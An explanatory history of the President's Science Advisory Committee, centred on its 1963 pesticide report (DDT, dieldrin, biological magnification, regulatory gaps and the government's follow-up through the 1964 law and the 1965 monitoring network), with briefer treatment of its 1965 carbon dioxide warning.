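# The 1963 pesticide report and the 1965 carbon dioxide warning of the President's Science Advisory Committee

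## The President's Science Advisory Committee and what its reports could do

The President's Science Advisory Committee (PSAC) was a group of scientists and engineers from outside the federal government who advised US presidents from 1957 to 1973. In *Use of Pesticides* (May 1963), PSAC told President John F. Kennedy that DDT and similar long-lasting pesticides were spreading through water, wildlife and people, and recommended eventually ending their use. In *Restoring the Quality of Our Environment* (November 1965), it told President Lyndon B. Johnson that burning coal, oil and gas would raise the carbon dioxide in the air by about a quarter by 2000 and might change the climate.

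The government acted on the two warnings at very different speeds. The Environmental Protection Agency stopped licensing DDT in 1972, nine years after the pesticide report. It did not formally rule that greenhouse gases endanger public health and welfare until 2009, 44 years after the carbon dioxide warning. PSAC had no power to regulate, spend public money or pass laws, so its recommendations took effect only if others acted on them.

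### The committee, its chairman and its staff

PSAC began as a Science Advisory Committee that President Harry Truman's administration set up inside the Office of Defense Mobilization, which managed production during the Korean War. The committee had little influence there. In October 1957, the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, and many Americans feared that their country had fallen behind in missiles and science. President Dwight Eisenhower then moved the committee into the White House and renamed it PSAC. The American Institute of Physics' *United States. President's Science Advisory Committee* dates this change to 21 November. Eisenhower also created the full-time post of special assistant to the president for science and technology, whose holder chaired PSAC. James Killian, president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), was the first. Jerome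 Wiesner held the post when PSAC reported on pesticides, and Donald Hornig when it reported on carbon dioxide.

The other members kept their jobs in universities, laboratories and companies. *Summary of Science Advisory Organizations* (2019) describes the usual arrangement as eighteen scientists and engineers who served staggered four-year terms and met in Washington for two days each month. The committee existed to give independent advice. A president could already get technical information from the departments, but each department had programs to defend. PSAC was supposed to give the president and the Budget Bureau, which reviewed spending plans, a check on what the same summary calls "sometimes self-serving recommendations".

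Two days a month was too little time to investigate a subject in detail, so PSAC did this work through panels, which were temporary groups of experts on one subject. Several hundred scientists served on them in all. A large panel could split the work among subpanels, each of which wrote one part of the report. The 1965 pollution panel had fourteen members and formed eleven subpanels. Five scientists made up the subpanel on carbon dioxide, and their chapter reached Johnson as one of many appendices. The others covered subjects that included sewers, farm waste and soil.

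Until 1962 the special assistant had no permanent office with a legal footing. Kennedy created one, the Office of Science and Technology (OST), through a reorganization plan that took effect on 8 June 1962. Kennedy (1962) explained in *Special Message to the Congress Transmitting Reorganization Plan 2 of 1962* that the National Science Foundation sat at the same level as other agencies and could not very well judge their programs, but an office beside the president could. The Senate had to confirm OST's director, and Wiesner took that job alongside his other two. The office had only a dozen or so scientists, but it supplied the staff for PSAC's studies. Colin MacLeod, a professor of medicine who chaired the pesticide panel in 1963, supervised the whole 1965 study as OST's deputy director.

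Physicists were the largest group on the committee, though not always a majority. Six of the eighteen people on a 1958 list, *President's Science Advisory Committee Members*, held professorships in physics or mathematical physics, and several others were physicists by training. In 1963 about six of the sixteen members were physicists and two came from biology or medicine. In 1965 about half were physicists. Eisenhower had wanted advice mainly on weapons and space, and the early membership suited that. In *Presidential Science Advice*, a memo for President Gerald Ford's staff, Simmons (1975) noted that the early members had worked together during the Second World War, either on the atomic bomb at Los Alamos or on radar at MIT. One of their successes was a panel under the physicist Hans Bethe, which gave American negotiators the scientific basis for talks on a nuclear test ban.

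Pesticides and pollution were new subjects for such a group. The panel system partly made up for this, since panel members did not have to belong to PSAC. The nine people on the pesticide panel included the head of an agricultural research station in Connecticut, a conservationist from the Massachusetts Audubon Society and the biologist James Watson, but no physicists.

President Richard Nixon ended PSAC in early 1973, and his *Reorganization Plan No. 1 of 1973* abolished OST and moved its functions to the National Science Foundation.

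### From a panel to a change in the law

Richard Garwin, a PSAC member and physicist at IBM, was impressed by the magazine instalments of Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring*, which appeared in June 1962. He gave out copies at the committee's next monthly meeting and pressed for an independent investigation of pesticides. According to *The Uses and Limitations of Science Advisors* (2019), a 1970s book chapter that Princeton University now hosts, Wiesner started a study several months later, after Kennedy had voiced concern. The Environment & Society Portal's *The US Federal Government Responds* credits Kennedy himself with requesting the study.

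Wiesner was the first person who could have stopped the report. He appointed the panels, and if a member's idea did not interest him, there was no obvious way to pursue it unless the president wanted it.

The panel could also weaken its own report. Members of advisory committees feel pressure to present a united front, and Harvey Brooks, who sat on PSAC for years, thought the great hazard was "platitudinous consensus", not conflict. An earlier National Academy of Sciences committee on pesticides and wildlife had made this worse by publishing only what every member of the relevant subcommittee approved. One person could therefore strike out a finding, and several committee members had close ties to the Department of Agriculture and to pesticide makers. None of PSAC's nine panelists came from a federal department or a chemical company.

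The panel could not stop a government department from carrying out its plans. While the panel was still meeting, officials from the Department of Agriculture described their plan to spray Norfolk, Virginia, with dieldrin, a pesticide considerably more toxic than DDT, to wipe out the white-fringed beetle. The panel objected vigorously in what one member remembered as a "long hot session", but the department sprayed Norfolk on schedule.

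After about eight months of work, the panel's draft went to the full committee, which could send it back or decline to adopt it. Three of the nine panelists, including the chairman, also sat on PSAC, which presumably made rejection less likely. The report then went to the president. He could stop it by doing nothing, because PSAC wrote for him and he decided whether anyone else would read it. Kennedy and Johnson both chose to publish, but only Kennedy asked the departments to act on the recommendations. He wrote that he had "already requested the responsible agencies to implement the recommendations", while Johnson asked them to "consider the recommendations and report to me".

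From this point, people who had not asked for the advice made the decisions. PSAC had none of the departments' legal powers, staff or money, and the Congressional Research Service's *Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP)* (2019) describes presidential science advisers as working "without statutory authorities". An agency that disagreed could argue its own case to the president and win. Although Wiesner was close to Kennedy, he lost a public quarrel with NASA over how to reach the moon. He and PSAC wanted to assemble a large spacecraft in Earth orbit and fly it straight to a landing, while NASA preferred, and later used, a rendezvous in orbit around the moon.

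The pesticide panel wanted several amendments to statutes, which could take effect only if both houses of Congress voted for them. New research programs also needed funding approval, first from the Budget Bureau and then from the congressional committees that controlled spending.

A report could fail at any of these stages, and several people could stop it simply by delaying. According to the Princeton-hosted chapter, information in a large bureaucracy passes through several layers of officials on its way up, and each of them can delete something. PSAC's advantage was that its reports bypassed these layers and went directly to the president, but this worked only as long as he wanted to hear from the committee. Skolnikoff and Brooks (1975), both former insiders (Eugene Skolnikoff had served on the special assistant's staff), concluded in *Science Advice in the White House?* that no law can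 create a close advisory relationship with a president who does not want one.

### Who decided about pesticides before 1963

A persistent pesticide stays toxic in soil, water or living tissue for years. DDT and dieldrin belong to a family of persistent compounds, the chlorinated hydrocarbons, which Americans used in greater tonnage than any other pesticides. Other insecticides, such as malathion, generally break down much faster, although some can be more immediately poisonous to people.

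Scientists reported both pesticide residues and carbon dioxide in parts per million (ppm). In tissue, 1 ppm means one milligram of the chemical per kilogram of fat or flesh. Americans with no occupational exposure carried an average of 12 ppm of DDT and its breakdown products in their fat, or 100 to 200 milligrams per adult. In air, a carbon dioxide level of 320 ppm, about the level in 1965, means 320 molecules of carbon dioxide in every million molecules of air.

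Two departments shared legal authority over pesticides. Under a 1947 law, a manufacturer had to register a pesticide with the Department of Agriculture before selling it across state lines. For products not used on food, such as lawn sprays and mothproofing chemicals for blankets, the department reviewed the manufacturer's data and decided alone. It judged whether the product posed an undue hazard to people and domestic animals when used as the label directed.

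If a pesticide was meant for food crops, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), part of the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare, could also be involved. The manufacturer had to list each crop and submit data on effectiveness and toxicity. If it could show that the pesticide left no residue on the crop, the Department of Agriculture could register the product without the FDA. Otherwise, the manufacturer had to petition the FDA to set a residue tolerance, the highest amount allowed on the food, before the product could be registered. The Department of Agriculture certified that the product was useful and gave an opinion on whether the proposed tolerance matched the residues expected in practice. Where the FDA had no data on human toxicity, its rule was to allow a hundredth of the lowest level that had caused any effect in the most sensitive test animals.

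If the Department of Agriculture refused to register a product, the manufacturer could demand registration in writing, and the law required the department to grant it "under protest". The label did not show this, so buyers could not tell such a product from one the department had approved. The department disliked these registrations and thought they evaded the purpose of the law.

The federal government also had no control over how people used a pesticide after its sale, except in its own programs and indirectly through checks on food. Wildlife had little protection. The registration procedure existed mainly to protect people and livestock, and the secretary of the interior, whose Fish and Wildlife Service was responsible for wild animals, had no established part in it.

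The Department of Agriculture also had reasons to favor pesticides. Its legal duties included promoting agriculture, and its local agents encouraged farmers to use the new chemicals. It also ran large spraying campaigns. In 1962 the federal government supported programs that treated more than 4 million acres, at a cost of about $20 million. A Federal Pest Control Review Board had examined such programs since 1961, but its members came from the four departments involved, including Agriculture. The board had many programs modified but never recommended ending one.

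### How carbon dioxide warms the lower air

Carbon dioxide is nearly transparent to visible light, so sunlight passes through it and warms the ground. The ground gives off this energy as infrared radiation. Carbon dioxide absorbs infrared strongly, particularly at wavelengths between 12 and 18 microns (thousandths of a millimetre), and then radiates energy in every direction, including back down. When the amount of carbon dioxide rises, less infrared escapes to space at first, so the ground and the lower air warm until the planet again loses as much energy as it takes in. The 1965 subpanel compared the gas to the glass in a greenhouse, the comparison that gives the greenhouse effect its name.

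The federal rules for pesticides, such as registration before sale, did not apply to carbon dioxide, and in 1965 no federal agency set limits on it. The Weather Bureau kept climate records, but through the 1950s its climatologists had mostly done routine processing of past data. The American Institute of Physics' *Government* (2026), a history of federal support for climate research, attributes much of the later trouble in organizing that research to a mismatch between the planet's climate and the way the federal government divides work among its agencies.

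## The 1963 report on the use of pesticides

Rachel Carson, a biologist who had written popular books about the sea, published *Silent Spring* in three parts in *The New Yorker*, on 16, 23 and 30 June 1962, and as a book that autumn. She argued that Americans were spreading long-lasting poisons over farms, forests and towns with little idea of their long-term effects on soil, wildlife or people. Most of the book dealt with slow harm from chlorinated hydrocarbons such as DDT. Carson also warned about the organic phosphates, which include malathion and some of the most poisonous chemicals known. According to Davis's *Banned*, a history of pesticides and toxicology, she wanted pest control to rely mainly on insects' natural enemies and diseases, with insecticides playing a minor part until farmers could phase them out.

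At a press conference on 29 August 1962, when only the magazine version of Carson's book had appeared, a reporter told Kennedy that scientists were increasingly concerned about long-term side effects of DDT and other pesticides. The reporter asked whether he had thought of having the Department of Agriculture or the Public Health Service look more closely. Kennedy, who had read Carson's articles, replied that they already were, "particularly, of course, since Miss Carson's book". According to *The Uses and Limitations of Science Advisors*, a panel of federal officials began an inquiry before the job passed to PSAC. If the officials had kept it, they would presumably have been judging pesticides that some of their own departments approved and sprayed.

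The first reviews by scientists were mostly critical of Carson. I. L. Baldwin, who chaired the National Academy of Sciences committee on pesticides and wildlife, wrote in *Science* that most scientists who knew the field felt "the danger of damage is slight". He did not explain how they could know this without the tests for cancer, genetic damage and birth defects that Carson had called for. When PSAC's panel started work, the best-known scientific opinion was against her.

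### The panel and the Department of Agriculture

Colin MacLeod's panel consisted of the Connecticut station head, the Audubon conservationist, two deans, a provost, the chairman of a biology department, and professors of biology, chemistry and medicine. None of them held a post in toxicology, but the discipline was still very young, and American toxicologists had founded their society only in 1961. Four technical assistants from the Office of Science and Technology helped the panel, and the departments of Agriculture, Interior, Defense, and Health, Education, and Welfare supplied information.

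The people from the Department of Agriculture were difficult to work with. One panel member recalled that they saw only a choice between using pesticides and giving them up, and would not discuss the merits or drawbacks of particular chemicals. This was a serious obstacle because the panel's main conclusions depended on comparing pesticides, for example by asking whether a short-lived chemical could replace dieldrin. Scientists from chemical companies told the panel that their products were safe and that developing new ones was expensive.

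Carson also met with the panel as a consultant for nearly a day. The panelists had expected her to sound like the more dramatic passages of her book, but found her much more moderate and sensible.

The quarrel over spraying Norfolk with dieldrin seems to have influenced the report. The panel listed four federal programs as failures of "eradication," the attempt to kill every member of a pest species in an area. One was the campaign against the white-fringed beetle, the target at Norfolk. The panel argued that controlling a pest instead usually needs less pesticide on less land and brings the same economic results. It still accepted eradication in some cases. Prompt spraying had wiped out the Mediterranean fruit fly in Florida three times in 33 years, and the panel thought this had prevented much heavier use of chemicals later.

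The panelists soon agreed on a position that differed sharply from the usual view in government and industry. Kennedy reportedly asked often about their progress and pressed them to work quickly. He released the report on 15 May 1963 as a short, 15-cent pamphlet.

### The benefits the panel affirmed

The panel described the benefits of pesticides before the hazards. Farmers had used pesticides for centuries, but the synthetic compounds of the previous twenty years had become the main way of controlling many pests and often the only one. The panel credited them, along with machinery, fertilizers and better crop varieties, with raising farm output so much that people in developed countries no longer experienced famine. Pesticides had also made some crops cheap that only the wealthy could otherwise have bought. Scale insects and fruit flies seldom spoiled citrus fruit any more. Meat cost less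 because ranchers no longer lost large numbers of cattle to tick fever and grubs. Growers of cotton, tobacco and timber depended on pesticides too.

The medical gains were at least as important. Insects and similar carriers spread malaria, typhus and yellow fever, and killing the carriers had limited these diseases in poorer countries and eliminated them from some places. Malaria still caused more deaths worldwide than any other disease, so the panel expected this use of pesticides to continue. It also warned that mosquitoes were becoming resistant. More than 100 established pests had already become resistant to at least one chemical that used to kill them, so even someone who cared only about the benefits of pesticides had a reason to look for other methods.

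This part of the report is weak because the President's Science Advisory Committee gave almost no figures in it. The report gives the number of young salmon that died in a river, but not how much food would be lost without DDT or how much of that loss other chemicals could prevent. Davis recounts that about a week after publication, Orville Freeman, the secretary of agriculture, told a Senate subcommittee that without pesticides the average family's spending on food would rise from a fifth of its income to a third. But Freeman was describing the effect of having no pesticides at all, which the panel had not proposed.

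The panel also did not think that farmers could simply switch to methods without chemicals. The Department of Agriculture had been importing insect-destroying organisms since 1888, and of more than 500 species, about 36 had worked partly or completely. The panel attributed this low rate to the way predators and prey have adjusted to each other. A predator that killed all its prey would starve, so some of the pests survive, often enough to damage a crop. Pests can also become resistant to their natural enemies, as Australia's rabbits were doing with the myxomatosis virus. The panel considered newer methods more promising. Workers had eliminated the screwworm fly from Florida by releasing large numbers of sterilized males, whose matings produced no offspring, but researchers had hardly tried this on other insects.

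The panel concluded that pesticide use had to continue if the country wanted to keep these advantages.

### How far the chemicals had spread

Americans used an estimated 350 million pounds of insecticides in 1962 on nearly 90 million acres, about one acre in twenty of the 48 contiguous states. They used weedkillers on roughly the same number of acres, and because some land received both, the two together covered about one acre in twelve. The average household bought more than one aerosol "bug bomb" a year.

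Wind, runoff and predators had carried DDT far beyond this land. Researchers had found it in most major American rivers, in groundwater, in migratory birds and in dairy products. They had also found it in the oil of fish that live far out at sea, at levels from less than 1 ppm to more than 300 ppm.

It had also been accumulating in people. Americans' body fat contained an average of 12 ppm, six times the 2 ppm that recent studies had found in England and Germany. There were no data for children.

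The best available evidence on whether 12 ppm of DDT in body fat was harmful came from a small group of volunteers who had taken up to 35 milligrams a day for months. Their fat reached an average of 270 ppm, more than twenty times the normal American level, and 18 months of general observation showed no apparent ill effects. The panel reported this result but did not rely on it, because a study of a few volunteers over 18 months could not show whether small doses over decades caused cancer or affected children, and the result for DDT could not be applied to other pesticides. The panel already had evidence that heavy exposure to certain chlorinated hydrocarbons and organic phosphates at work impaired people's nervous systems, though usually not permanently.

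Misuse of pesticides killed about 150 Americans a year, about half of them children who had come across the chemicals at home. The panel considered deaths from acute poisoning relatively easy to identify and prevent. It worried more about slow effects, which researchers had seen in laboratory animals but doctors would have trouble recognizing in patients. Most physicians did not know how widespread pesticides were, and the panel could find no federally sponsored research on the problem.

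### Dead birds, dead salmon and Clear Lake

The panel had much firmer evidence about wildlife. In the worst cases, bird deaths approached 80 percent in areas heavily treated with DDT against Dutch elm disease, heptachlor against imported fire ants, or aldrin or dieldrin against Japanese beetles. The panel said that some wildlife deaths came from carelessness, but others followed programs that workers had "carried out exactly as planned". If careful spraying could kill most of the birds in an area, training sprayers better would not solve the problem.

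DDT sprayed at half a pound per acre against the spruce budworm, a forest insect, almost eliminated a year's young salmon in the Miramichi River in New Brunswick, Canada, in 1954 and again in 1956. The spraying also removed the stream insects that young salmon eat, and these had not come back two years later. The salmon that survived were very thin. In British Columbia, crews who sprayed a pound per acre against another budworm took care to avoid the streams, yet nearly all the coho salmon died in at least four major streams.

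The fish in those rivers died soon after heavy spraying. Even a very small dose can become dangerous through biological magnification, the rise in a chemical's concentration at each step up a food chain. DDT and its relatives dissolve poorly in water but readily in fat, so an animal that eats contaminated food stores the chemical in its body. A predator that eats many such animals takes in what each of them stored. Prey that tolerate the chemical well can survive with a load that poisons the predator.

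The panel's best example was Clear Lake in California, where the chemical was TDE, a close relative of DDT.

| Where the TDE was | Concentration | Multiple of the level in the water |
|---|---|---|
| Lake water | 0.02 ppm | 1 |
| Plankton | 5 ppm | 250 |
| Fat of fish, if 200 ppm | 200 ppm | 10,000 |
| Fat of fish, if 2,000 ppm | 2,000 ppm | 100,000 |

The panel gave the range for fish fat only as hundreds to thousands of parts per million, so the last two rows are illustrations. The step from plankton to fish also looks steeper than it was, because it compares whole plankton with fish fat, where TDE collects. Suppose a fish had 1,000 ppm in its fat, fat made up 5 percent of its weight, and the rest of its body held almost no TDE. The whole fish would then average about 50 ppm. This is 10 times the level in plankton, compared with 200 times for the fat alone, and 2,500 times the level in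 the water.

Grebes, which are diving birds, ate the fish and died, although their fat held somewhat less TDE than the fat of the fish. The concentration in fat therefore did not rise at every step of the food chain. A regulator who tested only the lake water would have missed the danger, and one who measured residues in birds would also have needed to know how much TDE a grebe could tolerate.

Robins in Wisconsin and Michigan suffered in the same way on land. Towns sprayed their elms with DDT, earthworms ate the fallen leaves and accumulated the DDT without dying, and robins died after eating the worms. Other birds then moved into the empty territory, so a treated area could kill one group after another.

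The panel thought magnification threatened people less, because human food chains usually have only two or three links and farmers can control them. For example, the government limited residues on cattle feed to amounts that would not produce unacceptable levels in meat or milk. Commercial fishing was an exception, since fishermen cannot control what runs into the water.

### Testing for safety, and the case of dieldrin

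The panel found that the Department of Agriculture relied on well-designed experiments, with proper controls and large enough samples, to decide whether a pesticide worked. Its evidence for decisions about safety was weaker. A 1954 law had improved that evidence by making companies submit more data on toxicity, but the panel still judged it inadequate for some residue tolerances.

Dieldrin is the clearest example of the problem. When the FDA fed it to mice for long periods, as little as 0.5 ppm in the diet damaged their livers, and 10 ppm caused a fourfold increase in liver tumors. In another experiment, several pregnant dogs received 0.6 milligrams of dieldrin per kilogram of body weight. All 14 of their nursing puppies died, even though the mothers got no dieldrin after giving birth.

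With 0.5 ppm as the lowest level that had caused an effect, the FDA's one-hundredth rule gives:

0.5 ppm ÷ 100 = 0.005 ppm

This is five parts per billion. The panel did not print the American tolerance for dieldrin beside its evidence, so readers could not make the comparison from the report itself. FAO/WHO's *Dieldrin* (1970), from the United Nations agencies for food and health, gives some idea of the possible gap. It discusses a temporary tolerance of 0.1 ppm on vegetables, which is twenty times the calculated figure.

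The gap in actual exposure would be smaller than twentyfold. A tolerance applies to one food or group of foods, while the mice got dieldrin in everything they ate. If vegetables made up a fifth of someone's diet by weight, all carried the full 0.1 ppm, and nothing else contained any dieldrin, the whole diet would average 0.02 ppm, four times 0.005 ppm. Vegetables would usually carry less than the legal maximum, but other foods would carry some dieldrin.

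A more basic problem was that the rule works only if someone has found the lowest harmful dose, and to be confident of that, researchers must also find a slightly lower dose that has no effect. No one had found such a "no-effect" level for dieldrin, aldrin, heptachlor or chlordane, but the FDA had set tolerances for all four. If 0.1 ppm of dieldrin had also turned out to damage mouse livers, the same rule would have given 0.001 ppm. When Senator Abraham Ribicoff asked Bert Vos, an FDA pharmacologist, how the agency had chosen its figures, Vos said it had extrapolated from the effects of higher doses and compared related chemicals. Ribicoff asked whether this meant guessing, and according to Davis, Vos eventually conceded that it did.

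The FDA could approve a tolerance on weak evidence, but it did not lower one unless it believed it could prove in court that the hazard was greater than it had previously thought. The data behind approvals often stayed unpublished, and the panel wanted all of it published so that outside scientists could check it.

Food was also the better-regulated part of the system. Residues on food that crossed state lines were low and rarely above the legal limits. Food sold within the state that produced it was less reliable. Data from certain states showed residues well above the federal tolerance on 3 percent of the fresh fruit and vegetables in wholesale markets, and many states did no systematic sampling. The Department of Agriculture approved mothproofing products for blankets and sweaters, though no one had adequately studied how fast the chemicals pass from the fabric through human skin. The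 panel thought decisions clearly related to health belonged with the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare.

### The recommendations

The panel's first proposals were for monitoring pesticides. It wanted the health department to test for them in workers, in people with known repeated exposure and in a sample of the general population, including infants and mothers' milk. It also wanted a permanent network to track residues in air, water, soil, wildlife and fish, and federal money for states to check food that never crossed state lines.

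The committee's panel also recommended changes to existing practice. It wanted the FDA to finish its review of tolerances quickly. A group of scientists nominated by the National Academy of Sciences would then reexamine the toxicity data, starting with seven chemicals that included dieldrin, aldrin, heptachlor and chlordane. The panel also called for a better system to oversee federal spraying programs and to restrict or disapprove pesticide uses where there was "reasonable doubt" of safety. Under this standard, the government would not have to prove harm before acting. This would have been a large change, but the panel did not say how much doubt was reasonable or which official would decide.

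The same group contained the sentence for which the report is best known: "Elimination of the use of persistent toxic pesticides should be the goal." The panel proposed an "orderly reduction" toward this goal. As a first step, federal agencies "might restrict" wide-scale use of persistent insecticides, except where necessary to control disease carriers, and then persuade the states to do the same. The panel set no deadline and did not list the chemicals to be eliminated.

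The panel wanted the government to continue shifting research money from chemicals that kill many kinds of insects toward selective and short-lived ones, and toward nonchemical methods. It recommended that toxicity tests follow at least two generations in at least two warm-blooded species, look for tumors and other chronic effects, and check whether common pesticides interact with common drugs. Dow Chemical was already running three-generation studies, and Monsanto and others ran two-generation ones. Testing for interactions was harder. Arnold Lehman, an FDA toxicologist, calculated that testing 125 pesticides against 2,000 drugs would take about 250,000 tests, though the panel had asked only about the drugs and pesticides in common use.

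Four recommendations needed Congress to act:

- End protest registration, and give companies another way to appeal when the Department of Agriculture refused a product, possibly through public hearings.
- Put the official registration number on every label.
- Make clear that the pesticide law also protects fish and wildlife.
- Include money in the budgets of federal spraying programs to study how well they worked and what else they killed.

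Freeman strongly supported the first of these, as Ribicoff reminded a U.S. Senate hearing two weeks after the secretary had testified. The change was also fairly small, since only 23 of the 55,000 products registered since 1947 had gone on sale under protest. Some of these could be dangerous. Investigators had linked one, a device that continuously released lindane vapor in homes, to at least one death. But most of the pesticides that worried the panel, including DDT and dieldrin, had normal approval. None of the four amendments would have required anyone to reduce the use of persistent pesticides. For that reduction, its largest goal, the panel relied on departments that already had the power to restrict their own spraying and had mostly chosen not to.

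Finally, the panel wanted the government to teach the public about the dangers of pesticides as well as their value.

### Which of Carson's claims the panel accepted

The panel mentioned Carson once, near the end of its report, writing that people had generally been unaware that pesticides were toxic until *Silent Spring* appeared. The two texts overlap enough to compare, though the panel did not go through her book claim by claim.

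The panel agreed with most of what Rachel Carson had argued about wildlife in *Silent Spring*. It accepted that persistent pesticides had spread far from where people applied them and built up in food chains, and that normal spraying programs killed large numbers of birds and fish. It shared her dislike of mass eradication campaigns and her interest in biological control. It also agreed that regulators knew too little about the long-term effects of pesticides on people.

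The panel did not find that pesticide residues in food were making Americans ill. It treated cancer and birth defects as possibilities that needed study, and it called DDT's toxicity to people low. Carson was very worried about genetic damage, and a few weeks later she urged that the FDA hire geneticists to look for it. The panel's list of required tests covered reproduction and birth defects but had no separate test for genetic damage.

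Carson and the panel also ranked the chemicals differently. Davis reads Carson as believing that the organic phosphates were at least as great a risk to people and wildlife as DDT and its relatives. The panel acknowledged that these compounds had killed people, and that some pairs of them were ten times as harmful together as either one alone, but noted that most broke down quickly and that victims usually recovered fast once exposure stopped. It proposed eliminating only toxic pesticides that persisted. Under that proposal, a farmer who gave up DDT might switch to parathion, a phosphate far more dangerous to the person spraying it. The panel's answer was research into pesticides that would be both short-lived and selective, which did not yet exist for many uses.

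Carson and the panel disagreed most about the future of insecticides. Carson hoped they would eventually be phased out, while the panel expected farmers to keep using them and wanted safer ones. Even this gap may have been narrower in practice. In June 1963, Ribicoff asked Carson whether it was fair to say that she was not trying to stop the use of chemical poisons, and she agreed. She told his subcommittee that pesticides had brought benefits and that her concern was the serious side effects.

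Newspapers and magazines interpreted the report differently. Two Harvard professors were on the panel, and The Harvard Crimson said that the current use of insecticides was causing needless danger to public health, which was stronger than the panel's own wording. Time thought the report was at least partly an attempt to encourage laws that would control valuable chemicals without preventing their use. According to the Environment & Society Portal, Carson and the press saw the report as a vindication, and foreign reviewers often mentioned that Kennedy's panel had confirmed her claims. The panel did broadly confirm her claims about wildlife and the gaps in safety testing, but it left open the question of harm to human health.

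The report's effect on other scientists may have mattered more than the press coverage. The historian Zuoyue Wang credits it with reversing the scientific establishment's opposition to *Silent Spring*. *The Uses and Limitations of Science Advisors* gives a more cautious account, in which scientists still disagreed about pesticides but argued more about evidence and denounced Carson less.

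## What the government did about pesticides after 1963

When Kennedy released the pesticide report on 15 May 1963, he had already asked the departments to carry out the panel's recommendations, including by preparing "legislative and technical proposals" for him to send to Congress. His statement set no deadlines and put no single official in charge. Kennedy died six months later, so most of the work fell to the Johnson and Nixon administrations.

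Senator Abraham Ribicoff of Connecticut opened hearings on pollution the day after the report came out. The timing was lucky, since according to the Environment & Society Portal he had already announced the hearings on 4 April, the day after CBS broadcast a documentary about *Silent Spring*.

Protest registration soon caused a public fight. On 4 June, Ribicoff complained that the Department of Agriculture had refused to tell reporters which products companies were selling under protest (transcript in Senate Committee on Government Operations, *Interagency Coordination in Environmental Hazards*, 1963). He called this "utterly indefensible" and threatened to read the list in the Senate the next day unless the department released it by evening. He and Senator James Pearson of Kansas had introduced a bill to close the loophole the week before.

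Carson testified the same morning and strongly endorsed the panel's goal of eliminating persistent pesticides. She had new evidence of how far DDT traveled, because biologists had found residues in wild plants near Yellowknife in northern Canada, several hundred miles from any known spraying. Migrating waterfowl could have carried DDT north in their bodies, but this did not explain the residues in plants. She also wanted a law requiring advance notice of spraying programs, which the panel had not proposed. Some New Yorkers had learned only days beforehand that planes would spray their land for gypsy moths, too late to go to court.

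Most of the panel's recommendations led to some action, but at very different speeds. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which eventually dealt with the largest of them, did not exist until December 1970.

| What the panel recommended | What followed |
|---|---|
| Track residues in people, wildlife, soil and water | Four departments approved a national program in November 1965 |
| Recheck the toxicity data behind existing tolerances | Congress was still trying to speed up a general recheck of old pesticides in 1988 |
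| Improve oversight of federal spraying | A new committee was at work by 1965, with members from the same four departments as before |
| Restrict uses where there was "reasonable doubt" of safety | Congress left this standard out of the 1964 law |
| Reduce federal use of persistent pesticides | Interior restricted its use in 1964; Agriculture had been cutting back since 1958 |
| Eliminate persistent toxic pesticides | EPA canceled nearly all remaining uses of DDT in 1972 and acted on others later |
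| Shift research toward safer methods | The Johnson administration asked for more money in July 1964 |
| End protest registration | Congress did so in May 1964 |
| Put registration numbers on labels | Congress let the Department of Agriculture require them in May 1964 |
| Protect fish and wildlife under the pesticide law | Three departments made an agreement in 1964; Congress changed the law in 1972 |
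| Pay for field studies of federal spraying | The Department of Agriculture asked for money in July 1964 |

### The 1964 pesticide law

Congress's *Public Law 88-305* took effect on 12 May 1964, three days short of a year after the report, and immediately ended protest registration, including for products already on sale.

The panel had said that manufacturers still needed some protection against arbitrary decisions, and Congress gave them a good deal. A company that received a cancellation notice had 30 days to respond. It could ask for an advisory committee, whose members the National Academy of Sciences would choose and which had to include someone from a land-grant college, one of the state institutions that taught agriculture. The committee had 60 days to report, and the secretary of agriculture then had 90 days to decide. If the company disliked the decision, it had another 60 days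 to demand a public hearing, and the secretary had up to 90 days after the hearing to issue a final order:

30 + 60 + 90 + 60 + 90 = 330 days

This leaves out the hearing, which had no time limit, and a possible 60-day extension for the committee. The company could keep selling its product throughout. If it lost, it could appeal to a federal appeals court, but the order stayed in force unless the court suspended it.

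The secretary could avoid the wait only if he found that he had to suspend a product at once "to prevent an imminent hazard to the public". This was a much harder test to meet than reasonable doubt, especially for a chemical that does its damage slowly. The panel had also wanted companies' safety data published, but Congress required advisory committees to keep the data they received confidential.

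Ending protest registration in 1964 directly affected only 23 products, but it also meant that the department could take other pesticides off the market by refusing or cancelling their registration. Until then, if the department had refused to renew the registration of DDT or dieldrin, the manufacturer could have kept the product on the market by demanding registration under protest.

### An agreement about wildlife

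Congress left out the panel's proposed clause on fish and wildlife. The departments of Agriculture, Interior, and Health, Education, and Welfare had tried to deal with the problem themselves through an agreement that their secretaries signed between 27 March and 8 April 1964. Its stated purpose was to carry out the panel's recommendations on registration and tolerances. The Senate Committee on Commerce's *Pesticides Hazardous to Fish and Wildlife* (1968) reprints the agreement.

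Every week, the Department of Agriculture sent the other two departments a list of the registrations it was considering, and the health department sent a similar list of tolerances. A scientist in each department had one week to question anything on the lists. A question delayed the decision for three more weeks. A department that wanted to block a proposal had to object in writing, with scientific evidence. If the departments' scientists still disagreed two weeks after the first objection, the case went to the secretary with legal authority over the decision.

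The secretary of agriculture made the final decision on pesticide registrations. The Department of the Interior could now see proposals in advance and argue against them, but it could not veto them. It also had to produce evidence of harm, which was presumably difficult when nobody had tested a new chemical on wild animals.

On 1 April 1968 the House passed a bill that would have required the Department of Agriculture to put warnings about fish and wildlife on pesticide labels, based on the Department of the Interior's research. The health department told the Senate that this part of the bill was unnecessary because the departments already coordinated their work under the 1964 agreement. The Senate committee was still considering the bill that May, five years after the panel asked for wildlife protection.

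### Monitoring, research and the Mississippi fish kills

By late 1965 a Federal Committee on Pest Control was reviewing all the pest control work that federal departments carried out or paid for. Its members came from the same four departments as the earlier review board's, so they were still judging their own departments' programs, which the panel had complained about.

The new committee did produce the monitoring network that the panel wanted. The Department of the Interior's *Federal Committee Approves Pesticides Monitoring Program* (1965), a press release of 19 November, sets out the plan:

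- **People:** 1,950 analyses a year for each of several chlorinated hydrocarbons, comparing city dwellers, rural residents and people with heavy exposure, such as spray pilots.
- **Fish and wildlife:** fish from 50 sites twice a year, as well as mallards, starlings, eagles, oysters and clams.
- **Soil:** 20 heavily treated areas of farmland, each a mile square, and 32 sites with little or no pesticide use.
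- **Water:** monthly samples from 55 places on major rivers, using tests that could detect one part of pesticide in a trillion parts of water.
- **Food:** the FDA's existing tests of more than 25,000 raw food samples a year, about 1 percent of shipments, and of "market baskets" that matched two weeks of food for a 19-year-old boy.

Because it sampled animals as well as water, the network could also pick up biological magnification.

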